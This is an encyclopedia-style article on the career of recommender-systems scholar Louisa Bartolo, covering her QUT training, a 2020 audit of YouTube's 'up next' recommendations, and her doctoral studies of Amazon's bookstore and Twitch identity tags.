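# The career and research of Louisa Bartolo, scholar of recommender systems

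## Education, doctoral position and field of research

Louisa Bartolo is a media and communications scholar who studies recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks items such as videos or books to suggest to a user. She completed a PhD at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane in December 2023. While there, she was also a student member of the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Her research covers YouTube, the Amazon bookstore and the live-streaming service Twitch. Its guiding question, according to her ADM+S profile, *Louisa Bartolo*, is what it would mean "for platforms to nudge responsibly". A nudge in this sense steers people's attention without forbidding them anything, as a row of suggested videos or related books does.

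### Training and affiliations

Before she turned to platforms, Bartolo earned a BA in social and political sciences from the University of Cambridge and an MSc in international public policy from University College London, according to QUT Digital Media Research Centre's *Louisa Bartolo*. At ADM+S's *News and Media Symposium* in October 2021, an audience member asked how far research on cultural recommendation connects with political polarisation. Patrik Wikström, who was presenting a project on music streaming, answered that his team stayed away from political inferences. Bartolo disagreed, saying that cultural spaces that look non-political become political very quickly and that researchers have to grapple with that. She acknowledged that her background in political science might explain this instinct.

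No reliable public source gives the year Louisa Bartolo began her doctorate or any job she held before it. Her author notes at Internet Policy Review and Lawfare describe her as a PhD candidate at QUT and list no earlier job. By the October 2021 symposium, she was far enough along to present two case studies.

Bartolo did her doctorate at QUT's Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC), which works on communication, media and law. According to its *About the Centre* page, the DMRC also develops computational methods for studying communication and trains many graduate students from Australia and abroad. The research programs on her DMRC profile include Digital Publics, whose members study how people gather online around shared interests and issues, and how platforms and regulation shape those gatherings.

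ADM+S is larger, hosted by RMIT University in Melbourne with nodes at eight other Australian universities, including QUT. Its researchers come from the humanities, the social sciences and technology, and they work out how governments and companies can use automated decisions responsibly. Training new researchers is one of its stated objectives. When the federal education minister announced the centre in October 2019, UNSW Sydney (2019) put its resources at A$71.1 million. The federal government was to provide A$31.8 million of that over seven years, and universities and partner organisations were to provide the rest in money and in-kind support. The partners included the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and Google Australia, whose parent company owns YouTube.

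ADM+S lists three supervisors for her thesis, all then at QUT. Of the three, Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández has research interests closest to Bartolo's. She researches platform governance, online harms and algorithmic systems, according to QUT's *Assoc Prof Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez*, and moved to University College Dublin in January 2025. QUT's *Dr Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez* lists her 2018 article with Bernhard Rieder and Òscar Coromina on how YouTube's search ranking raises and lowers the visibility of videos. She and Bartolo have since written together on recommendation, online harms and humour, according to the publication list at the UCD Centre for Digital Policy.

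The other two supervisors are lawyers. Nicolas Suzor studies the regulation of the internet and of automated systems, and wrote *Lawless* (2019), a book on the rules platforms use to govern digital life. ADM+S's *Nicolas Suzor* also lists him as a member of the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. His work bears on one half of Bartolo's topic, what a company owes the public when its private rules determine what people see. Kylie Pappalardo is a copyright specialist. According to QUT's *Associate Professor Kylie Pappalardo*, she is interested in how automation, digital distribution and intellectual property law affect the reach and diversity of culture, and looks for policies that prioritise marginalised voices. This bears directly on the other half of Bartolo's topic, the demands of under-represented creators for more visibility.

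### How a recommender system works

Jeffrey Chan, a computer scientist at RMIT, explained at the 2021 symposium how recommender systems work. A system first collects evidence of what a person likes. This can be direct, such as a video rating, or indirect, such as the person's searches and how long they watched a video or stayed on an Amazon page. The system then looks for other users with similar records and suggests what those users enjoyed.

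A toy film service has four viewers. Mia has finished four action films. Tom finished the same four and a romance. Sara finished three of the four, the same romance and a documentary. Lee finished one of the four and the documentary. To recommend something new to Mia, the service scores each film she has not seen by adding up the number of films she shares with each viewer who finished it. The romance scores 7 (4 from Tom and 3 from Sara) and the documentary scores 4 (3 from Sara and 1 from Lee). The service therefore puts the romance at the top of Mia's page and the documentary below it, without using any information about genre.

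Commercial systems replace this counting with statistical models that use far more signals, and they may split the job into two steps. Rieder and Hofmann (2020) use a 2016 description to explain in *Towards platform observability* how YouTube did this. One model picked hundreds of candidates from all the available videos, and a second ranked them and selected the ones the viewer would see.

Chan pointed to faults that the toy service also has. It may recommend a romance to Mia, who dislikes them, because people who resemble her in other ways liked it. A film that nobody has finished yet gets no votes, however good it is, so viewers don't discover its maker. Similarly, small creators on YouTube or Spotify can get less exposure than their work deserves.

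Better engineering would help with some of this, but Chan's larger point was that users, the platform and content creators each want the ranking to maximise something different. In general, no ranking can maximise all of these at once. Mathematics can describe the trade-off, but Chan said it is up to the community to decide how to make it, and that computer scientists need social scientists and legal experts to work it out with them.

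In her talk, Bartolo took up Chan's remark that recommendations also affect people other than the user, platform and creator. She used the philosopher Silvia Milano's term "social externalities" for the harms that recommender systems cause to society rather than to the person receiving the recommendation. A shopper may be happy with the books a site recommends, but Bartolo argued that if those books lower people's regard for women, others are harmed. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well a system works, even though it is the measure a company has most reason to track.

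### From removal to recommendation

Platform governance means the rules and design choices platforms use to govern their users, and the laws states use to govern platforms. Much of the debate about it has focused on content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove, restrict or demote what users post. Bartolo told the ADM+S symposium that people had tended to think of moderation as removal, and she placed her research within a more recent shift towards what happens to the material that stays up. This is called algorithmic curation, the automated choice of which permitted content gets attention. Demotion overlaps with both moderation and curation, since a demoted post stays up but reaches fewer people.

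Removal and curation raise different problems. A removal is a decision about one post, and the person who wrote it can ask which rule it broke and can appeal. On Facebook or Instagram, the case may reach the board on which Suzor sits. Recommendation works by comparison, so putting one book at the top of a page pushes down others that broke no rule, and their authors never find out. Less is at stake for free expression, because readers can still find all of those books. But a platform can't avoid the problem by declining to choose, because any list has to put something first, and a list based on past clicks or sales favors whatever was already popular.

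Chan raised a commercial objection at the symposium. Platforms exist to make money, and if they recommend material for the good of society that users find less relevant, some users will leave. A company left to itself will therefore tend to optimise for keeping them. He thought that either the business model or the regulation would have to change. Bartolo's question about responsible nudging doesn't remove this conflict, but answering it means working out what a better recommendation would look like, which both a regulator and a willing company would need to know first.

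The answer probably differs between fields. Rieder and Hofmann observe that a ranking principle that is beneficial for music may be harmful for political material. That distinction is hard to apply to Bartolo's cases, because one of her search terms in Amazon's bookstore was "critical race theory".

### Algorithm audits and platform observability

Mark Sanderson, a professor of information retrieval at RMIT, told the symposium that academics understand in general how commercial ranking works, but companies keep the exact weights secret. He and Chan both saw some reason for this, because anyone who knew the formula could use it to push their own items up the list.

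Following the media scholar Taina Bucher, Bartolo proposed asking what algorithms do rather than what they are, and looking for patterns in their outputs over time. In her view, the public needs this information more than the formula behind an algorithm. Her method is the algorithm audit, which tests a system from outside by recording its outputs under set conditions. The researcher chooses the search terms, accounts and dates in advance, then collects and analyses the platform's recommendations.

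Rieder and Hofmann give examples of this kind of outside testing. The French broadcasting regulator studied YouTube's recommendations using the accounts of 39 employees and four fictitious users. Before Germany's 2017 parliamentary election, a group of media authorities, researchers and journalists recruited 4,500 volunteers, whose browsers recorded what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates.

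What researchers can study depends partly on how they collect data. Many platforms have offered an API, a convenient official channel through which outside software can request data. But when Rieder and Hofmann were writing, YouTube's API supplied "related videos" and left out the personalised recommendations that also appeared beside a video. Scraping, which means copying data from the pages that users see, does capture personalisation, but platforms can block it. Facebook sent a cease and desist letter to a New York University team that was collecting political advertisements this way.

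At the symposium, Bartolo named platform observability as an influence on her approach. Rieder and Hofmann propose it as a way to hold platforms to account by observing their behaviour over time, in addition to any disclosure of code. They use a spam filter to illustrate what an inspector would find inside the "black box". Users mark messages as spam or not spam, and the filter learns to associate every word with one label or the other. Every word contributes to each decision, so nobody can trace a decision to a single factor. Large platforms are harder still to inspect because their ranking is spread over many components, engineers keep changing those components, and users alter the results by changing their own behaviour. A regulator who inspects a platform on one day therefore learns little about how it will work the following month.

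From this they draw three principles. The first widens the standard from bias and fairness to the public interest, including cultural and political diversity. The second calls for continuous observation instead of occasional inspections. The third calls for enabling many actors to produce knowledge about platforms, so that it doesn't remain a private asset of the companies. They want these principles backed by law, since platforms can withdraw access they grant voluntarily. *Outside the Black Box*, a later paper, applies the idea to the European Union's Digital Services Act and finds that rules of this kind are beginning to complement the older kind of algorithmic transparency.

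Rieder and Hofmann's criticism of audits applies only partly to Bartolo's work. Much of it concerns official inspections of a system's inner workings, which an audit in her sense doesn't attempt. Their objection that audits capture only a snapshot does apply to her method, and the remedy is to repeat the measurements.

If the same few authors fill a list of recommended history books for months, a record of the recommendations establishes that readers were shown those authors. It can't by itself establish how much of the pattern is due to the platform's design and how much to its customers' buying habits. Rieder and Hofmann accept this limit because the first aim is to understand rather than to assign blame. The limit is tolerable for Bartolo when she is asking whether a platform should keep recommending such a list, but working out which change to the system would alter the list takes more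 than the outputs.

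## The YouTube recommendation study, 2020–2021

In 2019, YouTube announced changes to its recommender system in response to critics who accused it of spreading misinformation and extreme views. In January, YouTube wrote that it was drawing recommendations from a wider range of topics, because users had complained of seeing too many cookie videos after watching one recipe. It also promised to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting a fake cure. These videos would stay on the site, and YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content. In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* added that people watching borderline videos might see more videos from authoritative sources, such as top news channels, in the panel of videos to watch next. In December, YouTube's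 *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

Outsiders had little data with which to check any of this, so Bartolo and four colleagues at QUT recorded what YouTube's "up next" feature suggested in March and April 2020 (Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues, 2021). "Up next" is the list of videos beside the one that is playing, and YouTube plays from it automatically unless the viewer intervenes. The team's article, *What's "Up Next"?*, appeared in the journal *Media and Communication* in November 2021. Bartolo was the third author. Her supervisors Matamoros-Fernández and Suzor were the first and last authors, and the other two were Joanne Gray and Jean Burgess, co-author of a book on YouTube.

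### How the team collected the recommendations

The team used three search terms. "Coronavirus" was a news topic full of misinformation, on which YouTube could be expected to promote authoritative sources. "Feminism" was a contentious political subject on the platform and a good term for finding a range of viewpoints. "Beauty" is also contested, but it comes up less often in mainstream political debate.

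Once a day from 7 March to 22 April 2020, a program requested 20 videos matching each term from YouTube's API, sorted by upload date so that the team could find channels that were active at the time. A second program then collected the top five recommendations for each of those videos (step 1), the top five for each recommended video (step 2), and the top five for each of those (step 3). Each term could yield up to 3,100 recommendations a day (100 at step 1, 500 at step 2 and 2,500 at step 3), or 145,700 over the 47 days. The collection stopped when YouTube changed its API and the team could no longer search for new uploads in real time.

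For each day and step, the team ranked the ten most recommended videos and the ten most recommended channels, leaving out any that came up only once that day. It then checked which ones returned on other days, so that the audit would show more than a single day's recommendations. The team gave step 1 the most weight because viewers are most likely to watch those videos.

YouTube had promised more varied suggestions, which can mean several things. Source diversity is variety in who produces the recommended content, which the team judged by the channels' size and country. Content diversity is variety in the videos, including their viewpoints. For "feminism", for instance, the team checked whether the leading videos were feminist or anti-feminist. Social diversity is the representation of different identity and class groups, both on screen and among the videos' makers. A list can do well on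 one measure and badly on another. For example, if ten newsrooms interview the same politician, their videos come from many sources but offer only one viewpoint.

### What YouTube recommended

At step 1, the videos changed a good deal from day to day, while many of the channels stayed. These are the shares of the videos and channels in the daily top tens that came back on at least one other day:

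| Search term | Videos on more than one day | Channels on more than one day |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | 5.7% (16 of 281) | 49.4% (39 of 79) |
| Feminism | 11.9% (17 of 143) | 23.8% (30 of 126) |
| Beauty | 20% (17 of 85) | 31.4% (22 of 70) |

Part of the gap between videos and channels arises simply because a channel returns whenever any of its videos does. The differences between the topics are more informative. About half of the coronavirus channels returned, compared with less than a quarter of the feminism channels. The lists also varied less from day to day further down the chain. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means rankings with nothing in common, the average distance between the daily rankings of coronavirus channels fell from 0.87 at step 1 to 0.75 at step 3.

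For "coronavirus", large American news channels led at every step, filling 14 or 15 of the top 20 places. NBC News was always first, with 203 recommendations at step 1 and 1,030 at step 3. Its 203 were a small part of the 4,700 possible at step 1, as recommendations were spread across many channels. Fox News, which the team describes as important in spreading Covid-19 misinformation, rose from 17th at step 1 to 7th at step 3. The channels of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) were absent at every step, although the WHO was uploading videos and YouTube was telling creators to rely on both bodies. The sixth most recommended video at step 1 was an interview with Judy Mikovits, the discredited scientist behind the conspiracy video "Plandemic".

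For "feminism", TEDx Talks was the leading channel at every step, and the most recommended video at step 1 was a singing contest from James Corden's talk show. Among the videos about gender, the team found a clear anti-feminist trend. At step 2, all five of the most recommended videos either featured Jordan Peterson, a psychologist known for his criticism of feminism, or came out of a controversy over the Indian actress Neha Dhupia's comments on violence against women. One title was about destroying "pseudo feminists". Joe Rogan's podcast channel, where Peterson had attacked women's studies departments, rose from 16th at step 1 to second at steps 2 and 3. No channel in the top 20 at any step described itself as feminist. The first to appear was a South Korean channel, 37th at step 2.

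In its discussion, the team says that anti-feminist YouTubers dominated the suggestions for this term, a stronger claim than its rankings support. The most prominent of these channels, PeepOye Fame, ranked sixth at step 1, fifth at step 2 and 13th at step 3. Three of the top five videos at step 3 were about talent shows, language learning and weight loss. The absence of feminist channels is stronger evidence of a problem than the number of anti-feminist ones.

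For "beauty", news channels disappeared from the top 20. One publisher's "5-Minute" craft channels took eight or nine of the 20 places at each step, and the most recommended video throughout was a collection of cooking tricks. The team found the leading videos commercial and heavily gendered, with few people of colour. YouTube had offered many different videos, a kind of content diversity, but little viewpoint or social diversity.

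### Health, gender and the meaning of "authoritative"

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues concluded that YouTube treats topics such as vaccination and elections as important and factual enough for heavy intervention, and gender and beauty as less so. YouTube drew a similar distinction in *The Four Rs of Responsibility*, writing that relevance, newness and popularity work best for music and entertainment, while authority matters most for news, science and history. Feminism doesn't fit well in either group, because it isn't entertainment and no institution has the standing on it that a health agency has on a virus.

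This is why the team, following Bernhard Rieder, holds that a "good" recommendation can be defined only for a specific issue. The coronavirus results show that defining one is difficult even where authorities exist. YouTube had named Fox News and CNN among its authoritative sources for both search results and the "watch next" panel, but had promised videos from public health institutions only in search results. Placing Fox News high in the list and leaving out the WHO was therefore roughly what the company had said it would do. The team objects to the standard itself, which rewards a news partner's status more than the accuracy of a particular video.

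It is harder to say whether the intervention caused the pattern, because the team had no comparable recommendations from before 2019, and a very large newsroom uploading coronavirus videos every day might have led the list without help. An earlier dataset gives the team's reading some support. In *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, Huang and Yang (2024) analysed 1.7 million "up next" recommendations from 2019, also gathered without any viewing history. YouTube was on average three times as likely to recommend entertainment as news, and it led viewers from news to entertainment far more often than the reverse. The feminism chain in 2020 also drifted towards entertainment, in the form of talent shows, while the coronavirus chain stayed with news, apart from some late-night comedy about the news. A special effort on coronavirus would keep that chain on news, but a pandemic that filled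 the news could have done so too.

### Limits and rival explanations

The team names the lack of personalisation as a significant limit. Its program used no account or cookies, so it recorded what YouTube shows a viewer with no watch history. The program also ran from an Australian internet address, which probably explains why *60 Minutes Australia* ranked so high for "coronavirus". The study describes outcomes but does not try to prove what caused them.

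The study also sorted search results by upload date. YouTube sorts by relevance by default and offers upload date as one of three alternatives, according to *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), an audit of Covid-19 misinformation in YouTube search. An ordinary person searching for "feminism" would therefore have started from different videos. Starting from the newest uploads favours whatever people are arguing about that week, and the Dhupia controversy broke just as the collection began. The controversy may therefore make up a larger share of the study's results than of a typical viewer's suggestions.

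The team offers two other explanations for the anti-feminist videos. One is a data void, Michael Golebiewski's term for a search that turns up few or no results, usually because the query is obscure. *Data Voids* (Data & Society, 2018), by Golebiewski and boyd, explains that a search engine with little good material to return is more likely to return bad material, and describes how manipulators exploit these gaps. New feminist videos could have been scarce on a given day, even though "feminism" is not an obscure word and the team points to popular feminist YouTubers who were active on the platform. The singing contests and weight-loss talks also suggest that the system was short of relevant material.

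The other explanation is viewer demand. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Hostile sexism, which a survey had measured two years earlier, strongly predicted time spent on what they call alternative channels. They estimated 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest score and 383 minutes for those with the highest. Only 3% of participants who didn't already subscribe to alternative or extremist channels watched a video from one of these channels through a recommendation. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarises similar work by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who found that people's political tastes on YouTube closely matched what they read elsewhere.

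The QUT results could reflect other people's tastes, but not the viewer's own, because the viewer was a program. If many people who opened videos about feminism went on to watch Peterson, the system would suggest Peterson to a newcomer too. Demand would then explain the pattern, but it wouldn't settle whether YouTube should recommend Peterson to people who had shown no interest in him.

### The rabbit-hole dispute and later audits

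Much of the debate about YouTube concerns "rabbit holes", chains of recommendations that lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces the dispute from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who proposed in 2018 that the system promoted increasingly extreme content to hold attention. A large audit in 2020 found paths leading to extremist videos, while Ledwich and Zaitsev found that the algorithm favoured mainstream media. Later researchers emphasised subscriptions, links from other sites and the supply of extreme videos. The QUT team didn't score videos for extremity, so its data can't settle the dispute. Rogan and Fox News ranked higher further along the recommendation chain, but NBC News and TEDx Talks stayed in first place throughout.

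The best comparison is *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), for which 1,639 Americans followed recommendations while logged into their own accounts in fall 2020. Some clicked whatever interested them, and others followed a fixed rule, such as always taking the first suggestion. YouTube kept offering videos similar to the current one, and the range narrowed as people went on, much as the QUT lists became more repetitive. People drifted towards moderately conservative content whatever their politics, but not towards the extremes. Republicans saw more conservative suggestions than others only when they chose videos for themselves. These results give little reason to think that the QUT team missed a path to extremism by leaving out personalisation. Personalisation does mean, however, that a stranger's list is a poor guide to what a particular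 viewer would see.

In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a difference that an audit without accounts can't detect. They ran 160 automated accounts, half "male" (watching mainly cars, sport and gaming) and half "female" (watching mainly style and personal vlogs). All the accounts watched the same share of political videos. YouTube recommended more politics about crime and defence to the male accounts, and more about international affairs and culture to the female ones. Political news made up a modestly larger share of late recommendations for the female accounts (17.2%) than for the male ones (13.4%).

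A later audit found the opposite of the coronavirus result for established news. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, sent automated viewers with no history through the French "News" section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Between the first and fifth videos, recommendations of established outlets fell by 28.6%, while those of YouTube's own creators and political figures rose by 27.5%. Like the QUT team, they can't tell how far this reflects the supply of videos, but it suggests that newsrooms' strong position in the coronavirus lists was specific to that topic or time. On YouTube Shorts, the platform's short-video feed, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, found that recommendations drifted from politically sensitive subjects towards entertainment and favoured videos that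 were already popular.

The anti-feminist finding has had more support, though mostly from small studies. *Unprompted and unwarranted* (Thomas, 2022) cites the QUT article and reports on ten accounts set up to pose as young Australian men and boys. YouTube recommended misogynistic or anti-trans videos to all of them, often through Peterson's videos, but didn't generally push them to more extreme politics. Eight of the ten had begun with right-wing material, so the study is weak evidence about other young men. Dublin City University's *Recommending Toxicity* found anti-feminist content in the feeds of all its male test accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts, including those that hadn't looked for it. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that YouTube still recommended videos of Andrew Tate, an influencer it had banned, to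 accounts that had never watched him.

ISD's next test had the opposite result. For *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), analysts trained three accounts posing as men of about 30, one each on cryptocurrency, Minecraft and stand-up comedy. Over two weeks they found no rabbit holes, little harmful content and no clear political slant. YouTube may have improved, but these accounts posed as older users than the teenagers of 2024 and had shown no interest in politics.

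None of these audits repeated the search for "feminism", and doing so has become harder. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter, reports that YouTube's API no longer offers the functions that once made such studies common. The QUT figures cover 47 days in 2020, so they don't show what YouTube recommends now.

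## Doctoral research on Amazon and Twitch, 2021–2023

The YouTube study had found heavy intervention on coronavirus and little on feminism, and Bartolo took up that contrast in her doctoral research. At the ADM+S symposium on 6 October 2021, she said that platforms like YouTube and Amazon had long been reluctant to get involved in contested social and cultural issues. She wanted to know what responsible recommendation would look like on those issues.

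In her thesis, Bartolo examines what it would mean for platforms to nudge responsibly. Answering that usefully requires both a standard of responsibility and a way to check platforms against it, and ADM+S describes the thesis as combining conceptual work with algorithm audits. Her two case studies are the Amazon bookstore and Twitch, where people broadcast themselves live, often while playing video games.

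Bartolo outlined both cases in a short talk at the symposium, about two years before she finished. The talk and a few brief profiles cover her questions, her reasons and some early observations, but not the number of books or streamers she recorded, the final design of her audits or her conclusions.

### Contentious history in Amazon's bookstore

Bartolo was studying how Amazon recommends books about contentious historical issues. One of her search terms was "critical race theory", a body of scholarship on how law and institutions sustain racial inequality. By 2021 it was also at the centre of a political fight in the United States, so a search could return the scholars' own books, attacks on them, or both.

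Her main example in the talk came from another Amazon category, women's studies history. She said its top bestseller had for months been a book by Ben Shapiro, an American right-wing commentator whom she described as notoriously anti-feminist. The book was *Facts Don't Care about Your Feelings*, and its sequel was second. She added that clicking on either one led to suggestions for more books by Shapiro and similar writers.

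This was a spoken observation, without dates or a count, and it covers two parts of the store that work differently. A bestseller list ranks the books in a category by sales, so a political book that sells widely can top a small history category because someone has filed it there, even if few readers of women's history want it. Overland's *Before ChatGPT, there was Rekognition* describes an earlier case that shows how much such labels matter. In 2009, about 57,000 books by and about LGBTQIA+ people disappeared from Amazon's search results, bestseller lists and sales ranks, allegedly because an employee had mistakenly marked them as adult material. If Shapiro's position came from a label, Amazon could change that position without changing its recommendation software.

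The suggestions that follow a click work more like the toy film service that recommended a romance to Mia, since the store looks at what other customers bought and offers more of it. *Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes an independent audit of this feature at Amazon.fr and at Fnac, the largest French bookstore. Researchers collected the "Other customers also bought" suggestions for tens of thousands of books, mostly non-fiction on social issues, as a visitor with no account or browsing history would see them. The books formed tightly linked groups with similar content, so a reader who keeps clicking on suggestions will tend to stay among books that resemble the first one.

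The French result makes the second part of Bartolo's observation plausible, since a customer browsing within such a community would find that one Shapiro book leads to more. But the result comes from another country's store and has no bearing on the bestseller list. The clusters may also simply reflect customers who buy several books on one subject. The auditors reply that using customers' purchases to choose the suggestions is itself an editorial choice. That seems right, because a bookshop could also put a critic's reply next to a polemic, as some human booksellers do.

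Amazon's public defence is that a bookseller should give customers access to a variety of viewpoints, including books that some of them find objectionable. This is a good argument against removing Shapiro's books, which Bartolo didn't ask for in her talk. It is a weaker defence of Amazon's recommendations, because a store can stock every viewpoint and still show a particular reader only one. ISD's *Recommended Reading* (2021), a study of conspiracy theories and extremist books on Amazon, distinguishes selling a book from promoting it.

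How much this matters depends partly on whether readers take a recommendation as advice. When an audience member asked about this at the symposium, Chan said that people probably treat entertainment suggestions casually and trust news recommendations more, especially from a source that has served them well before. History books resemble both entertainment and news. In *Selling Books with Algorithms*, Muenchrath (2024) treats an algorithm's recommendation as a performance whose authority is partly imagined and depends on its cultural setting. Readers looking at history books can easily mistake a label that reports only sales for a judgement about quality.

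### Fairness and identity on Twitch

Bartolo chose Twitch, which she admitted might seem odd for a thesis on social responsibility, because it belongs to a gaming culture that she called toxic and misogynistic. She also chose it because the company had just changed its recommendations in the name of fairness, by which she said Twitch seemed to mean giving smaller streamers more visibility on its home page.

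Twitch had also added more than 350 identity tags in May 2021, including "transgender", "Black", "disabled" and "veteran", which streamers can attach to their broadcasts so that viewers can find them by group. Until then, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch is adding over 350 new tags*, the company had wanted tags to describe what was happening in a stream, such as a first playthrough of a game, rather than the person streaming. An LGBTQIA+ tag was the exception. Streamers had asked for the new tags, and BuzzFeed News' *Twitch Streamers Say The New Identity-Based Tags Have Made The Platform Better* names Veronica Ripley, who streams as Nikatine, as an important voice behind the "trans" tag. WIN.gg's *Twitch launches new identity tags and people are already upset* reports that Twitch conceded the change "took us too long".

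Bartolo planned to use the tags to examine how fair and how diverse the home page was, with diversity understood as social diversity. An invented home page with ten places shows how this differs from Twitch's idea of fairness:

| Invented home page | Places for small channels | Places for women |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | 2 | 1 |
| Page that favours small channels | 6 | 1 |
| Page that favours women | 2 | 5 |

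The page that favours small channels gives them three times as many places as before, but still only one place goes to a woman. The page that favours women does so only by promoting those who already have large audiences, so small channels gain nothing. On the real site, one change might serve both aims, for instance if most women on Twitch had small channels. An audit could test this.

At the symposium, Wikström described a similar disagreement about music. Spotify, like Twitch, had picked a measure on which it was improving, and was proud that 57,000 artists now generated 90% of its revenues, about four times as many as six years earlier. By the company's own figures, these were still fewer than 1% of the roughly eight million artists on the service, and music creators complained that a few established names were succeeding at everyone else's expense. Earlier research had found that people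 were listening to more artists from more countries, but that the songs sounded increasingly alike.

Standard technical measures wouldn't show the difference between the invented pages either. Sanderson mentioned normalised discounted cumulative gain, the formula most academics use to judge a search engine. Each result gets a relevance score, which the usual version of the formula divides by the base-2 logarithm of the result's position plus one. A result in first place counts in full, one in third place counts for half and one in seventh place for a third. The sum of these values is divided by the sum for the best possible order to give a score between 0 and 1. If a viewer would enjoy twenty streamers equally, any ten of them score a perfect 1, whether five are women or none are. Bartolo returned to Sanderson's point about evaluation and said the usual ways of thinking about diversity had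 sometimes been too narrowly technical.

### What voluntary tags can't measure

The tags gave Bartolo streamers' own statements of their identity, which researchers rarely have. The alternative, guessing someone's gender or race from a face, voice or name, is unreliable and intrusive. Tags are optional, however, so a streamer without a "female" tag may be a man, a woman who prefers not to announce her gender, or someone who has never looked at the settings.

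The gaps on Twitch probably aren't random, which makes them matter more. When the tags arrived, critics warned that they would help harassers find targets, although streamers told BuzzFeed News that the tags had improved their experience. Inverse's *Lesbian gamers say Twitch is failing them* reports that Jess Bolden, an esports analyst who streams the shooting game *Rainbow Six Siege*, was excited when Twitch announced the tags, but it also describes lesbian streamers who are tired of being harassed and undervalued there. Some of the people whose visibility Bartolo wanted to study therefore had a reason to stay out of her data.

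Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people are streaming, 300 of them are women, and 100 of those women use the tag. Women hold three of the ten places on the home page, which matches their share of streamers. If those three are well known and leave the tag off to avoid abuse, an audit will find no tagged women on the home page, compared with 10% across the site, and will wrongly report a bias against women. If well-known women are instead more likely to use the tag, the audit can miss a real bias.

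A researcher could reduce the problem by checking a sample of streamers' own public descriptions, or by asking streamers why they use or avoid tags. Even with perfect tags, the researcher would still have to decide whether to compare the home page with everyone streaming at that moment, all Twitch accounts or the general population. Women's share differs between these groups, and the choice depends on what the researcher thinks the home page is for.

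### Diversity with a purpose

Pappalardo, who chaired the session, asked the panel what diversity meant to them and how recommender systems should promote it. Bartolo answered by citing Natali Helberger, who studies news recommendation and argues for diversity "with a mission". On this view, it is odd to treat diversity as good in itself. As an example, Bartolo said that hardly anyone would aim for an even split between material for and against vaccination. A designer has to decide what diversity is meant to achieve and then work out which kind would achieve it.

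Helberger's work on news recommendations begins with the kind of democracy people want to live in. *Recommenders with a Mission*, a 2021 paper she wrote with Sanne Vrijenhoek and four others, proposes ways to measure the diversity of news recommendations on that basis. Bartolo studies recommender systems outside news, and said the questions there concern social justice, inclusion and representation.

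Bartolo's own search term, "critical race theory", shows why the goal of a list has to come first. A list meant to explain the theory should put the scholars who developed it at the top, while a list meant to explain the political fight also needs the theory's prominent opponents. Both lists are defensible, and counting viewpoints is not a way to choose between them.

However, the vaccination example is easier than Bartolo's own cases, because almost everyone who wants a balanced list also wants people to avoid disease, and there is good evidence about which advice helps. Disputes about feminism are partly about what social justice requires. Someone who admires Shapiro could accept that diversity needs a goal, choose open political argument as that goal, and be content with the bestseller list. By Helberger's argument, a platform must therefore state and defend its aim, but this doesn't establish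 that Bartolo's aim is the right one.

One way to avoid stating an aim is to leave the choice to users. Sanderson remembered that during George W. Bush's presidency, a search for "miserable failure" returned the White House website. He asked the person in charge of the algorithm whether that was right, and the person replied that "it's what the internet wants". Sanderson thought no search company would say this today. A Google employee had told a workshop about five years earlier that the company was turning to sources it trusted for medical questions, because the subject was too important to leave to the algorithms.

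Bartolo extends this kind of care to culture because of Milano's idea that a recommendation may satisfy its user and still harm other people. Chan gave the example of a navigation app that sends drivers down residential streets, where the people who live there have no say. Similarly, Bartolo argued that a home page can please its viewers and still keep gaming spaces homogeneous. Her case is harder to prove. Residents can count the cars, but any effect of a book list on how people regard women is slow and hard to separate from the effect of everything else they read. Bartolo proposed studying what an algorithm does, which starts with its outputs, but a record of the books it listed doesn't show how the list changed readers' views.

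### When social goals cost money

Chan's warning that users may leave if a platform shows them less relevant material applies more to some parts of Bartolo's cases than to others. Someone who has opened one of Shapiro's books may well want another, so replacing that suggestion with a feminist history could lose Amazon a sale. But people who open the women's history category are probably looking for women's history, so moving Shapiro down that list would make it more relevant and serve both social and commercial aims.

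Business and social aims partly agree on Twitch too. Twitch presented its tags as a way for creators to be discovered and for viewers to find communities they would want to call home, which serves the business as much as the community. The aims conflict more on the home page, which has so few places that one given to an unknown streamer can't go to a popular one. DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* explains why this worries a platform funded by advertising: even short-term gains in use give it a larger audience to sell. The same piece warns that ranking for engagement can contribute to illegal content, overuse and threats to fundamental rights.

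Nobody on the panel estimated how many users would leave, and the objection depends on that number. A platform could find out by showing two rankings to randomly chosen groups and comparing how many people in each group return. An outside audit can't do this, because it records what a platform recommends and not what people do next. Wikström's team had spent four years building a relationship with a streaming company, and obtained three years of data on about 150,000 users and 3.5 billion streams. Such data can show how listening changes over time, but without randomly assigned groups it is hard to separate the effect of recommendations from the tastes of the people who rely on them.

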